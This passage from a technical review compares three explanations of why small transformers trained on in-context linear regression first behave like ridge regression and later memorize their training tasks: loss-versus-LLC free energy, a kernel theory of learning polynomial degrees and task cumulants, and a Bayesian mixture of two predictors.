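Carroll and colleagues expect gradual shifts between these cases as M increases. All three predictions agree with the observed paths, but this is a weak test because the researchers knew those paths when they proposed the explanation. Measuring the losses and LLCs directly is a better test.

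### The measurements at the end of training

The loss is easier to check than the complexity. Carroll and colleagues evaluated the ridge and dMMSE formulas on sequences from each pool of training tasks and found that the gap between their losses shrinks as M grows. Each trained transformer had a loss close to that of the predictor it resembled.

The team then estimated the LLC of the fully trained networks. For ridge they used the network trained on a fresh Gaussian task for every sequence, and the estimates for large M converge to its value. For dMMSE they used the networks trained on few enough tasks to end at dMMSE. These estimates rise with M and cross the ridge value at about the pool size where the detour begins. This is the most impressive result in favour of the explanation, because the estimates come from the region around the final weights, while the detour appears in the predictions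 during training. The three smaller networks gave qualitatively similar results.

The LLC of the networks that end at dMMSE levelled off above M = 32, which did not fit this explanation. Carroll and colleagues call this surprising and suggest that the fully trained networks may approximate dMMSE incompletely.

Between M = 32 and M = 128, the critical time rose nearly fivefold, from 3,180 to 14,700 steps. If the LLC gap is constant over that range, as the plateau suggests, only a shrinking loss gap can delay the crossing. But telling 128 tasks apart takes only two more bits of information than telling 32 apart, and dMMSE gets those from about one more example, so the loss gap should fall by perhaps a quarter. By this rough estimate, the crossing would come less than 50% later. The formula could still account for the delay if the LLC of a faithful dMMSE network keeps growing. However, nobody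 has measured such a network at these pool sizes, and the networks that training actually produced are arguably the relevant ones.

The comparison with ridge is also uncertain for two reasons. First, the LLCs of the models trained on few tasks may be underestimates. Correcting them would raise the curve at small M and move the crossing to a smaller M. Only a small correction is compatible with the explanation, because the models trained on up to 4 tasks went straight to dMMSE. Second, the ridge LLC was estimated from a network trained on unlimited tasks, and a ridge-like network may have a different LLC at finite M.

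### The LLC during training

Estimates from fully trained networks give little information about the moment of transition. Carroll and colleagues therefore also considered that the solutions influencing a network in mid-training might differ from those it reaches at the end. They could not directly isolate these intermediate solutions, so they ran the LLC estimator on checkpoints throughout every model's training and looked for changes near the critical time.

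Apart from the models with very few tasks, all the curves broadly resemble that of the model trained on unlimited tasks. They have an early plateau, perhaps while the network makes nearly the same prediction for every context, and the LLC falls towards the end of training. Against that background, three patterns appear:

- For some of the smaller pools that produce a detour, the LLC spikes at about the critical time. Carroll and colleagues read this as a transition from a simple early form of ridge to a complex early form of dMMSE.
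- For larger pools that still produce a detour, the spike is weaker or absent. The LLC is still somewhat higher than in the model with unlimited tasks, and it ends higher.
- For the largest pools, the curve follows that of the model with unlimited tasks for the rest of training.

The spikes come closest to a direct observation of the proposed mechanism, since they show complexity rising when the network starts to move away from ridge. They are missing for the larger pools, where the detour comes latest. Carroll and colleagues think the general late decline in the LLC may hide a rise in the models trained on these pools, so there is no evidence either way for them. They suggest finding a way to prevent the decline and repeating the measurement.

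The decline is awkward for the explanation in another way. In the earlier regression study with unlimited tasks, the loss kept improving while the LLC fell. If the constants are ignored, a solution with a lower loss and a lower LLC has the lower free energy at every n, so a Bayesian learner would not have visited the more complex solution first, as the network did. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, when discussing grokking, that their trade-off does not cover transitions that lower complexity, although terms missing from the simple formula could in principle produce them.

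### Where the Bayesian analogy has held

Levine describes Watanabe's theory as exact only for Bayesian learning, which uses data to reweight all possible networks. A transformer instead trains from a single starting point by following noisy gradients, each computed on fresh data, and its weights are not sampled from a posterior. Levine lists the connection between the theory and gradient descent as an open problem.

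The most careful comparison so far is in a much smaller network. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied an autoencoder, a network that must reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow layer. The input has six numbers, only one of which is nonzero at a time, and the narrow layer has two. The network represents each input number as an arrow in the plane, and its main solutions arrange these arrows as regular polygons. The team derived the exact loss and LLC for some of these solutions. The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and an LLC of 7, and the hexagon has a loss of 0.04819 and an LLC of 8.5.

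The ratio of the gaps is 1.5/0.02055, or 73, which puts the crossing at about 445 examples (calculated). Chen and colleagues added an estimate of the constant terms and predicted 601. They then sampled the posterior for a range of n, with ten data sets at each size, and found that it shifted from pentagons to hexagons between 600 and 700 examples. For this network, at least, the free energy formula predicts what a Bayesian learner does at a modest n. The prediction depends heavily on the scale of the loss. The paper's likelihood contains a factor of one half that its loss omits, and including it would move the prediction to about 1,300 (calculated).

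The team then trained the same network with stochastic gradient descent on a fixed set of 1,000 examples, starting the runs near a square to make transitions easier to see. The loss stayed level near one known solution, then dropped as the network moved to another. The estimated LLC jumped up at every drop. The network moved through the solutions in the order that the formula predicts, from inaccurate and simple to accurate and complex.

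The correspondence did not hold for every individual transition. The shift from pentagon to hexagon, which the sampling had confirmed, never appeared in training. Chen and colleagues explain that the posterior can shift between two solutions even if they are far apart or separated by a high loss barrier, but a network that moves in small steps may be unable to. They propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that every transition seen in training has a matching Bayesian transition, but not necessarily the reverse. Their analysis supports this for most of the transitions they saw and is inconclusive for two whose Bayesian counterparts would occur at small n.

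If that hypothesis is right, the observed move from ridge to dMMSE should have a Bayesian counterpart, and comparing the losses and LLCs of the two solutions is one way to look for it. But a Bayesian transition does not guarantee that the matching change will happen in training, and the theory has no formula for how many steps it would take.

Other work gives the analogy partial support. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model the late stage of stochastic gradient descent as diffusion through a porous material. They conclude that, for reasonable training settings, the distribution of weights settles locally into a tempered Bayesian posterior, in which the data count for more or less than usual, adjusted for which regions the optimiser can reach. Their result applies to a steady state, which a network passing near ridge has not reached. *Langevin dynamics along the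 zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) describes the evidence that local search favours solutions with low LLCs as growing but empirical.

### Training steps are not samples

*You Are What You Eat* (2025) states explicitly that the explanation assumes the optimiser's preferences at training step t match those of a posterior for some n that increases with t. This n cannot be the number of sequences seen.

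With M = 128, dMMSE has usually identified the task after three to seven examples, while ridge's squared error is still higher by about 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. Averaged over 16 positions, this gives a loss gap of about 1, a hundred times the gap in the worked example. With an LLC gap of 20, the crossing would come at about 90 sequences, less than a tenth of the first batch. The model's critical time was step 14,700, after about 15 million sequences. The formula would put the crossing there only if the LLC gap were about 910,000. A network with 2.65 million weights can have an LLC of at most half that number, or about 1.3 million (all calculated).

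So either the number of samples in the formula has to be far smaller than the number of sequences, or training has to be slow for reasons the formula leaves out, such as the thousands of steps it takes to learn to use the context at all. This does not refute a qualitative analogy, and Carroll and colleagues never equate steps with samples. But the critical times support the formula only in that they rise with M.

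### Terms and solutions the comparison leaves out

Carroll and colleagues get a simple crossing rule by assuming that the lower-order terms of the two free energies cancel. *Programs as Singularities* (2025), which applies the same theory to Turing machines, notes that the log log n and constant terms can be comparable in size to the leading terms. In the autoencoder, including the constants moved the predicted crossing from about 445 to 601.

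These terms could matter more in a transformer. Chen and colleagues approximate the constant by the prior density at each solution, which for a standard normal prior contributes half the squared length of the weight vector. In the worked example with a loss gap of 0.01, if the squared length of the dMMSE weights were greater by 200, which is less than 0.0001 per weight, the crossing would move from 19,800 to about 30,700, or to about 8,000 if it were smaller by 200 (calculated). The published measurements do not constrain a difference that small. Carroll and colleagues grant that these terms could influence the result, especially at low n, and leave them to future work.

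The transient solution also may not have an LLC at all, since the definition requires a local minimum of the loss. If a ridge-like network were at a local minimum for finite M, small gradient steps would tend to keep it there, and only noise or a large step could push it out. Because the networks leave, they may have been near a saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others, or on a slope with no critical point nearby. Levine explains that the definition fails at a saddle because some nearby weights have a lower loss, so the volume of weights that do at least as well does not shrink to zero. How to replace the definition at saddles is an open problem even for deep linear networks, whose saddles are known exactly.

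The main analysis avoids the difficulty by using a network trained on unlimited tasks instead, for which ridge is the true optimum. The LLC is then well defined, but for a different network and different data. The estimates made during training are for the transient networks themselves, but the LLC may be undefined at those points.

### The failure with many tasks

As n grows, the loss term outweighs the complexity term, so the formula predicts that dMMSE must eventually replace ridge at every finite M. However, the models trained on 362 or more tasks stayed near ridge. Carroll and colleagues report this discrepancy and consider several possible explanations, including limited capacity, too little training, a loss of the network's ability to change, and a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian inference, but reach no firm conclusion.

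Their general reply to these objections is that they do not claim networks perform Bayesian inference. They propose that an unknown principle, which they call "dynamic internal model selection", governs training, and that loss and the LLC are major factors in it. As support, they cite dynamical systems theory, in which the shape of a function around its critical points affects the paths that descend it.

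This makes the position easier to defend but harder to test. If the unknown principle can differ from the Bayesian one, then networks that never leave ridge are evidence against only the Bayesian version. A stronger test would need a rule for how the trade-off between loss and complexity changes with training steps, so that researchers could predict a critical time from the LLCs and losses of two solutions before measuring it.

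## The explanation from polynomial degree

Carroll and colleagues treat ridge and dMMSE as separate solutions with different losses and complexities. Turnbull and Simon propose that a network learns only dMMSE, and learns it in pieces. The first pieces add up to something close to ridge, and later ones turn it into dMMSE. On this account, a ridge-like network has not finished learning dMMSE, so its success on new tasks is a form of underfitting.

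Turnbull and Simon derived this from kernel regression, a method simple enough that researchers can calculate which parts of a function it learns first. They then tested whether transformers behave similarly.

### What kernel regression learns first

Kernel regression predicts the output for a new input by comparing it with the training inputs. For the comparison it uses a kernel, a fixed function h(z, z′) that measures how similar two inputs are. The prediction for z is

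$$f(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, h(z, z_i),$$

where z₁, …, z_n are the training inputs. The method chooses the numbers a_i to fit the training outputs, usually with a small penalty. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, describe the same calculation in two steps. The kernel turns each input into a long list of features, and the method fits a linear function to them. These features never change, whereas most neural networks adjust their features during training, which researchers call feature learning.

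Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Spectral bias and task-model alignment explain generalization in kernel regression*, worked out what the method has typically learned after n examples. They split the target function into the kernel's eigenfunctions. An eigenfunction φ_i is a function that the kernel only rescales:

$$E_{z'}\bigl[h(z, z')\,\varphi_i(z')\bigr] = \lambda_i\, \varphi_i(z).$$

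The scale factor λ_i is its eigenvalue. On average, the method has learned a share

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \zeta}$$

of the i-th component of the target, where the threshold ζ falls as n grows. If ζ is 0.001, the method has learned 91% of a component with eigenvalue 0.01 but only 9% of one with eigenvalue 0.0001. It therefore needs fewer examples for components with larger eigenvalues, a tendency known as spectral bias.

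Without a penalty, the shares of all the components add up to n. Components with large eigenvalues take up part of this total even if the target does not contain them, so the method may need many examples to learn a useful component with a small eigenvalue.

Turnbull and Simon use kernels that depend only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them. They approximate such a kernel by a power series in the dot product,

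$$h(z, z') \approx \sum_{\ell \ge 0} \frac{c_\ell}{\ell!}\,(z\cdot z')^\ell.$$

The ℓ-th power compares the degree-ℓ polynomials formed from each input. If the coefficients c_ℓ shrink quickly, so do the eigenvalues, and the kernel learns low-degree polynomials first.

### A straight line through an S-curve

The earlier worked example, with the two training tasks 1.0 and −0.5, shows why a partly learned dMMSE can resemble ridge. Every input there equals 1, and σ² = 0.25. After n examples with an average label of ȳ, the dMMSE estimate simplifies to

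$$0.25 + 0.75\,\tanh\bigl(3n(\bar y - 0.25)\bigr).$$

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The estimate therefore passes through 0.25, the mean of the two tasks, and levels off at −0.5 on one side and 1.0 on the other.

Suppose a learner can predict only with a constant plus a multiple of ȳ. After four examples from a training task, ȳ is usually near 1.0 or −0.5, and the best straight line is 0.25 + 0.9(ȳ − 0.25), which passes close to both tasks. If the labels come from the new task and average 0.6, the line and ridge both give 0.565, while dMMSE gives 1.00 (all calculated).

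The training loss did not measure accuracy on the task 0.6, but a straight line that is nearly right at both training tasks is also nearly right between them. Adding terms in ȳ³ and higher powers bends the line into the S-curve, which lowers the loss on the training tasks and raises the estimate for the task 0.6 to 1.0.

### Sorting dMMSE by degree

In the general problem, each input z to the kernel is a whole context, made up of K examples and a new input x. This makes z a list of (D + 1)K + D numbers, or 152 for D = 8 and K = 16. The target is the label of x. With unlimited training data, kernel regression would learn dMMSE.

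One can find how much of a polynomial φ is in dMMSE by averaging y·φ(z) over the training data, where y is the label of x. This works because dMMSE is the average of y given the context. Turnbull and Simon can therefore work directly with averages over the tasks instead of using the complicated formula for dMMSE.

Polynomials of even degree can be ignored. Reversing the sign of every input and every noise value also reverses every label, including y, but leaves an even polynomial unchanged, so the product of the polynomial and y averages to zero.

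Each successive main term of odd degree involves one more statistic of the task pool. The sum s of y_j x_j over the K examples has average Kt for a given task t, so each factor of s contributes one copy of the task vector, and the label of x contributes one more.

| Degree | Main term | Statistic of the M training tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x alone | mean |
| 3 | s · x | covariance |
| 5 | products of two entries of s with x | third cumulant |
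| 7 | products of three entries of s with x | fourth cumulant |

In general, the cumulant of order q first appears in full at degree 2q − 1, although parts of it can appear at lower degrees. A cumulant contains only information that is not already in the lower-order statistics. The fourth cumulant, for example, is the average fourth power of deviations from the mean, minus three times the squared variance. For the tasks 1.0 and −0.5 it is 0.316 − 0.949, or about −0.63 (calculated). For a Gaussian, the third and all higher cumulants are zero.

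Replacing the M training tasks in the dMMSE formula with a Gaussian of the same mean and covariance gives exactly ridge regression with that mean and covariance. dMMSE differs from ridge for the full task distribution because of the tasks' higher cumulants, and because the mean and covariance of a finite pool differ slightly from those of the distribution it was drawn from.

A learner that adds terms in order of degree therefore first predicts with the mean task. It then learns the regression term s · x and performs much like ridge. Finally, it adds the higher-degree terms that identify individual training tasks.

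The explanation also fits the results for very small pools. After subtracting their mean, M tasks span at most M − 1 directions, and the degree-3 term recovers nothing in the others. With D = 8, 4 tasks span at most three directions, 8 tasks span at most seven, and 16 random tasks span all eight. In Carroll and colleagues' runs, the detour towards ridge first appeared at 6 tasks and came close to ridge with 16 or more.

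### How much of ridge the degree-3 term contains

The regression term is only an approximation to ridge. To turn s into an estimate of the task, a learner has to multiply it by some number η. For a Gaussian task with no noise, the best choice is

$$\eta = \frac{E[t\cdot s]}{E\|s\|^2} = \frac{KD}{K(K+D+1)D} = \frac{1}{K+D+1}.$$

The average of s is Kt, so the average estimate is the true task t multiplied by K/(K + D + 1). For K = 16 and D = 8, this factor is 16/25, or 0.64. With K = 64, it would still be only 0.88.

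*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) proves that the best single layer of linear attention outputs the same estimate, ηs · x, when every sequence has a fresh Gaussian task. One step of gradient descent on the examples, starting from zero, also gives this estimate. The paper's formula for η includes the noise and works out to 1/(K + D + 1 + σ²), which lowers the factor from 0.64 to 0.634 at σ² = 0.25 (calculated).

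The factor is well below one because the inputs are random. The matrix XᵀX is only roughly K times the identity, and ridge corrects for its irregularities by inverting XᵀX + σ²I, which a polynomial of degree 3 can't do. In this setting and at this context length, ridge recovers about 96% of the task vector on average, and its squared error on a new task is about 0.26 above the noise. The error is about 2.9 for the best degree-3 predictor and 8 for a model that always predicts zero (all calculated).

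Ridge also contains terms of degree 5 and above. The most important one still uses only one label at a time, and Turnbull and Simon calculate that it recovers a further K(D + 1)/((K + D + 1)(K + D + 3)) of the task. That is 0.21 here, which would raise the total to about 0.85. But its eigenvalue is lower than those of the degree-5 terms that carry the third cumulant, so unless the pool has no skewness, a kernel starts to memorize before it has learned this part of ridge.

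Transformers seem to do better than that. In the experiments of Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal with 256 tasks, the transformer matched ridge at every context length when its loss on new tasks was lowest. So it had learned ridge's higher-degree terms before it learned much about the individual tasks, which the order of degrees alone does not explain. Turnbull and Simon conjecture that networks with feature learning often learn the useful degree-5 term early when the tasks have little skewness.

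### Experiments without feature learning

The theory relies on approximations. It assumes that the coefficients c_ℓ fall fast enough for each degree to be learned separately. Turnbull and Simon only sketch a proof, but they support the theory with numerical checks. They computed the eigenfunctions and eigenvalues from 25,600 contexts for four kernels and pools of 1 to 256 tasks, and these agreed well with the theory. Predicted learning curves for a Gaussian kernel also matched the measured errors. The formula for the error fails in one dimension, but they saw no such failure in higher dimensions.

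Their main kernel experiment used D = 5, K = 7, M = 16 and σ² = 0.1. As the number of training contexts rose, the error on the training tasks fell steadily. The error on new tasks fell towards ridge's as the kernel learned the degree-3 term. The theoretical curve, which extends to 10¹² contexts, then rises to dMMSE's error, but the measurements stop at 50,000 contexts, before this happens.

This experiment is easier than the general problem partly because the kernel is hand-built. An ordinary kernel would need about K²D²/2 contexts to reach the degree-3 term, since it has to learn that many useless degree-2 polynomials first. Turnbull and Simon knew the form of dMMSE, so they made the kernel linear in x and kept only polynomials of even degree in the examples. Every remaining term has odd total degree, which removes the degree-2 polynomials.

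Second, they adjusted the inputs in each context so that XᵀX was exactly a multiple of the identity. The matrix inverse in the ridge formula then reduces to a number, so ridge is exactly a multiple of s · x. The experiment therefore tests the order of learning in a case where ridge has no terms above degree 3. How close the model comes to ridge depends partly on that choice.

To train on more data, they turned to random-feature networks. Such a network has two layers, with the first frozen at random values, so training adjusts only a linear combination of fixed features. As the number of features grows, the network approaches kernel regression. When they solved for the best output weights directly, the error on new tasks fell below dMMSE's after about 4,000 contexts but stayed well above ridge's.

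The clearer result comes from training with stochastic gradient descent on fresh contexts, with D = 4, K = 5, M = 8 and σ² = 0.05. The error on new tasks fell below dMMSE's between about 10⁵ and 10⁶ contexts, as the network learned the degree-3 term. It rose again after about 10⁷, as the network learned a degree-5 term. Turnbull and Simon averaged the results over three trials.

This is the most direct evidence for the theory, because the loss turns and the higher-degree term appears in the same run. The sample counts mean less, because a smaller batch might have reached the same point with less data. Each step used 1,024 contexts, so 10⁵ to 10⁶ contexts correspond to only about 100 to 1,000 steps (calculated).

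A network with fixed features can therefore enter a ridge-like phase and then leave it. This is the basis for the claim that in-context learning does not need feature learning. The claim covers linear regression in a few dimensions, with a kernel designed for the problem. Turnbull and Simon agree that feature learning makes in-context learning more efficient.

Related work removes other parts of the transformer. *MLPs Learn In-Context* (2024) found that networks without attention learn in context about as well as transformers with the same amount of computation, although those networks learn features. *Context-Scaling versus Task-Scaling in In-Context Learning* (2024) removed the key, query and value weights, the learned matrices that control attention, and the simplified model still matched a GPT-2-style model on linear regression.

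### Four tasks that a network did not memorize

Turnbull and Simon then tried to get generalization from as few tasks as possible. They chose four tasks in three dimensions whose mean is exactly zero and covariance exactly the identity, so the four task vectors must be the corners of a regular tetrahedron. With these tasks, K = 96 and σ² = 0.05, a random-feature network began to fit the degree-3 term after about 10⁶ contexts and performed nearly perfectly on new tasks. It had still not memorized the four tasks when training ended after nearly 10⁹ contexts.

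The result shows that a model can generalize from a few well-placed tasks, so the number of tasks alone does not determine whether it generalizes. However, the result comes from a single run, and the authors expect the network to memorize eventually.

It is also weak evidence that Gaussian statistics prevent memorization. A tetrahedron is far from Gaussian, since its third cumulant is not zero. The long context probably explains more of the lack of memorization. With 96 examples, the degree-3 factor is 96/100, and the degree-3 term accounts for about 96% of the variance in the noiseless labels (calculated). All the other terms together account for only about 4%, so memorizing would reduce the loss very little. The input also has 387 numbers, so there are many more polynomials of degree 4 and 5 than for the 29-number input in the experiment where the network did memorize.

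In another experiment they varied M from 1 to 1,024 with D = 8 and K = 15. As M grew, the random-feature networks' error rose on the training tasks and fell on new tasks, with most of the improvement on new tasks coming by about M = 64. This resembles the task diversity results for transformers, but Turnbull and Simon stopped each run once its error on new tasks came within 0.01 of the value predicted for the best degree-3 solution. The sweep therefore shows that the degree-3 solution gets closer to ridge with more tasks, but not which solution the networks would have reached with longer training.

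### Changing the statistics of the tasks in a transformer

The experiment with transformers is the most important for transient ridge, because these networks do learn features. Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer transformers on pools of 256 tasks with D = 8, K = 16 and σ² = 0.25. Every pool had a mean of exactly zero and a covariance of exactly the identity, but the pools differed in their higher cumulants.

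For the first pool they drew 256 Gaussian vectors and adjusted only the mean and covariance. For the other two they chose 128 vectors and added their negatives, which makes every odd cumulant zero. They then moved the vectors with a numerical optimiser until the fourth cumulant was either close to zero or 0.3 times its starting value. The table gives the size of the third and fourth cumulants as the square root of the sum of their squared entries.

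| Pool of 256 tasks | Third cumulant | Fourth cumulant | Behaviour in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 1.6 | 5.2 to 5.7 | approaches ridge, then memorizes first |
| Symmetric, fourth cumulant reduced | 0 | 2.39 | approaches ridge, then memorizes later |
| Symmetric, fourth cumulant removed | 0 | at most 0.002 | approaches ridge and stays near it |

All the transformers approached the ridge solution first, and the delay before they memorized grew as the fourth cumulant shrank. The dMMSE predictors for the three pools have only slightly different errors on new tasks, so Turnbull and Simon argue that differences between the target solutions do not explain the delay.

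The explanation from loss and complexity, at least in its simple form, does not easily account for this. Every pool has the same number of tasks, and dMMSE should have about the same advantage over ridge on the training tasks. A symmetric pool also contains only 128 independent vectors, so a network could store it with half as many numbers. If difficulty depended only on how much the network has to store, symmetric pools would be easier to memorize, but the transformers took longer to memorize them. The free energy formula could still explain the delay if networks that implement dMMSE for these pools have higher LLCs, but Turnbull and Simon did not estimate any LLCs.

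The experiment is an imperfect test of the fourth cumulant's effect. The random pool differs from the others in its third and fifth cumulants as well as its fourth, and the optimiser also penalised the sixth cumulant in both symmetric pools. The comparison between the two symmetric pools is cleaner, since neither has odd cumulants and their construction differs mainly in the target for the fourth. A symmetric pool with its original fourth cumulant (7.95 in the reduced case) would have separated the effect of symmetry from that of the fourth cumulant, but the paper reports no such run.

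Training was also fairly short. Each transformer was trained on 19.2 million sequences (300,000 steps of 64), about an eighth of the number in the runs of Carroll and colleagues (calculated). The pool with no fourth cumulant still differs from a Gaussian. Its 128 free vectors have 1,024 coefficients, enough to cancel the 330 independent entries of the fourth cumulant in eight dimensions but not the 1,716 of the sixth (a rough count). Turnbull and Simon expect a model to use these remaining statistics to memorize, but much later.

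They conclude that generalization depends on how Gaussian the training tasks are, not on how many there are. The comparison at fixed M supports the first claim well, but the second is too strong as a practical statement, because in a random pool the number of tasks largely determines how Gaussian the pool is.

### Degree or statistics?

The theory links low-degree polynomials, which are simple functions, to the mean and covariance, which are simple statistics of the data. In kernel regression, these two kinds of simplicity go together because each cumulant first appears in full at a fixed degree. In other networks, one can occur without the other.

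*Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) describes the two tendencies as related but notes that neither directly implies the other. *Position* (2026), an essay on the study of training dynamics, also distinguishes spectral bias, which concerns the learned function, from the tendency to learn low-order statistics first. It adds that both might be side effects of a bias towards patterns that occur often in the training data.

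The transformer experiment supports only the version about statistics. Turnbull and Simon changed the cumulants of the tasks and saw the expected change in timing, but they did not measure which polynomials the transformers had learned. The match with ridge at every context length suggests that transformers do not stop at degree 3. They may first learn a full ridge-like rule from the mean and covariance, and then respond to the higher cumulants. If so, the main idea of the theory would hold, but transformers would not learn the polynomial degrees in the order it predicts.

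Other evidence makes this plausible. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, trained transformers on natural language and tested them on copies of the text that preserved interactions between words only up to a chosen order. The transformers stopped improving on low-order interactions while still learning higher-order ones. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) found that image-generating networks began to use correlations beyond pairs of pixels only after about 1,000 training steps.

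The closest parallel is in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024). Early in training, the networks in that study did well on artificial data that matched the low-order statistics of the training set and were otherwise as random as possible, but they later lost this ability. Such data are Gaussian when the matched statistics are the mean and covariance. The out-of-distribution loss in the regression experiments is a similar test, with Gaussian tasks in place of Gaussian inputs, and it also falls early in training and rises later.

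### How far a fixed-feature theory reaches

Some networks that learn features still learn polynomials of the data in the order that kernel theory predicts, as Karkada and colleagues found for multilayer perceptrons trained on images. Those networks receive an image as one list of numbers, much as Turnbull and Simon's kernels receive a context.

A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so once it can multiply a label by its input and add up the results, it can do so for any number of examples. A kernel that takes the context as a flat list doesn't share what it learns across positions, and the number of contexts it needs for the degree-3 term grows with K². This fits the finding in *Context-Scaling versus Task-Scaling in In-Context Learning* that multilayer perceptrons with flat inputs improve with more training tasks but not with longer contexts, while transformers improve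 with both. The kernel theory therefore poorly predicts how much training a transformer needs, even if it correctly predicts the order of events.

According to the theory, if memorization adds terms to the ridge-like solution, removing them should restore some of the lost ability on new tasks. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind on a three-block transformer that had first improved on new regression tasks and then overfitted to its training tasks. The experiment used Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a network's outputs are to changes in its weights, to find and remove memorized information. This closed about half the gap to the best model from early stopping but worsened performance on the memorized tasks. The same kind of operation on the attention layer only hurt performance.

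Recovering half the gap suggests that part of the earlier solution survives memorization, as the theory predicts. It could also mean that the network keeps a separate ridge-like mechanism alongside a memorizing one. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, and it did not examine polynomial terms.

Turnbull and Simon contrast their theory with explanations that posit "competing memorizing and generalizing circuits", and they list Carroll and colleagues among these. That description fits only loosely, because Carroll and colleagues compare solutions, meaning regions of the weights, by their loss and LLC, and their argument does not require two mechanisms inside one network. The two papers disagree about whether ridge is a solution in its own right or a stage in learning dMMSE. Turnbull and Simon also do not fit curves to training runs, unlike the accounts that describe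 a network as a mixture of the two predictors.

Apparently no one has published an independent replication of the cumulant experiment. Turnbull and Simon say that they used language models to help construct proofs and draft the appendices that expand ridge and dMMSE, and that they checked all the output themselves. The transformer result is the easiest part to check, because it requires only the recipe for the pools and an ordinary training run. Repeating it with 2¹⁰ or more tasks, or with the 2-layer networks of Carroll and colleagues, would show whether the higher cumulants also control the timing in the settings where other researchers have measured it.

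## The explanation from weighing two predictors

Turnbull and Simon explain the ridge-like phase by the order in which a learner picks up the parts of dMMSE. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Daniel Wurgaft, Ekdeep Singh Lubana and four co-authors instead model a transformer's outputs as a weighted average of two predictors, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. In regression, these are dMMSE and ridge. Most of the weight is on ridge early in training and on dMMSE later. The weights are those of a Bayesian learner that compares the predictors' fit to the training data and their complexity.

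The approach comes from rational analysis, a method in cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best response to an environment, given limits on computation. It does not require access to the network's parameters.

### How the mixing weight changes

For a given context, the predicted output is

$$\text{output} = p\cdot\text{dMMSE} + (1-p)\cdot\text{ridge}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}.$$

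The mixing weight p is the posterior probability of dMMSE, and η is the logarithm of its odds against ridge. After N training steps,

$$\eta = \gamma\,N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \log 2\,\bigl(C_{\text{dMMSE}}^{\,\beta} - C_{\text{ridge}}^{\,\beta}\bigr),$$

where ΔL is the amount by which ridge's average loss on training sequences exceeds dMMSE's, and C is a predictor's complexity in bits. The team fits α, β and γ to the transformer's outputs. (The last two are unrelated to the sampler settings with the same names in the LLC estimates.)

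The first term is the evidence for dMMSE. It would grow in proportion to N for an ideal Bayesian learner, but networks learn less and less from each new batch. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that the loss at step n is a constant plus A/n^α, a power law often seen in neural networks. They add up the part above the constant over N steps and divide by the predictor's own loss, which gives an effective number of samples proportional to N^(1−α).

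The second term comes from the prior, which gives a predictor of complexity C a probability proportional to 2^(−C^β). This term stays fixed during training, whereas the complexity term in the free energy formula that Carroll and colleagues used grows with the logarithm of the sample size.

| Fitted parameter | What it controls | Effect of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| α | how quickly further training loses its value as evidence | the mixture moves to dMMSE much too fast |
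| β | how much extra complexity counts against a predictor | the penalty on dMMSE is much too strong |
| γ | how much evidence a given difference in loss provides | the fit gets worse |

Because γ rescales the loss, the formula avoids having to convert squared error into a log-likelihood. But in the derivation, γ includes the predictor's own loss, which differs between ridge and dMMSE and changes with M, so fitting a single γ for all values of M is an approximation.

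Suppose α is 0.5 and γΔL is 0.05. The table gives the share of dMMSE for two sizes of the complexity penalty, the second term of η. These values are illustrative, not fitted.

| Training steps | Share of dMMSE, penalty 5 | Share of dMMSE, penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.0002 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.007 |
| 20,000 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| 40,000 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

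Doubling the penalty quadruples the time to the halfway point, because the evidence grows only with the square root of N.

The first row is wrong about real networks, since an untrained transformer does not perform ridge regression, so Wurgaft and colleagues apply the formula only after a minimum amount of training. They find the best possible mixture at each checkpoint and wait until its error is close to the lowest it reaches, which for regression means no more than 10% of the way from its lowest value to its highest. The formula therefore explains why a network moves away from ridge, but the simplicity of ridge can only loosely account for how the network came to behave like ridge.

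### Complexity as the length of compressed code

In principle, C is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that implements the predictor. No algorithm can compute this length, so the team estimates it by compression. They take the Python code for each predictor, remove comments and unnecessary spaces, and add any stored numbers the code needs. They compress the code and numbers together with four standard programs and use the smallest compressed size as the estimate.

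A program that implements ridge regression doesn't need to store any tasks, but one that implements dMMSE must store all M task vectors. Random coefficients compress poorly, so the complexity of dMMSE grows roughly in proportion to M once the table of tasks is much longer than the rest of the program.

An exponent β below 1 greatly weakens the prior's preference for the simpler predictor. If dMMSE takes 16,000 bits and ridge takes 4,000, the prior odds against dMMSE are 2 to the power 12,000 with β = 1, about 10¹⁹ to 1 with β = 0.5, and only about 3 to 1 with β = 0.2 (calculated). A value well below 1 is hard to interpret as a pure preference for short programs, and the team regards it as an allowance for how hard a predictor is to implement in a transformer.

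A predictor's complexity for a transformer may have little to do with the length of its Python code. The compressed files leave out PyTorch, the software library that both predictors call, so a matrix inverse counts as one short instruction, whereas a transformer has to build it from attention and feed-forward layers. Wurgaft and colleagues call the assumption that the two kinds of complexity are related a crucial limitation, and suggest that measures such as the LLC might improve on code length. Code length has the practical advantage that it can be computed for the exact predictors, while the LLC can be computed only for networks that approximate them.

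### The regression experiment

The linear regression transformers use the GPT-NeoX architecture, an open design similar to GPT-2, with one attention head per layer and 64 numbers to represent each token. Each trained for 100,000 steps on batches of 128 sequences, or 12.8 million sequences in total, a twelfth of the number in the runs of Carroll and colleagues (calculated). The learning rate rose for 5,000 steps and then stayed constant.

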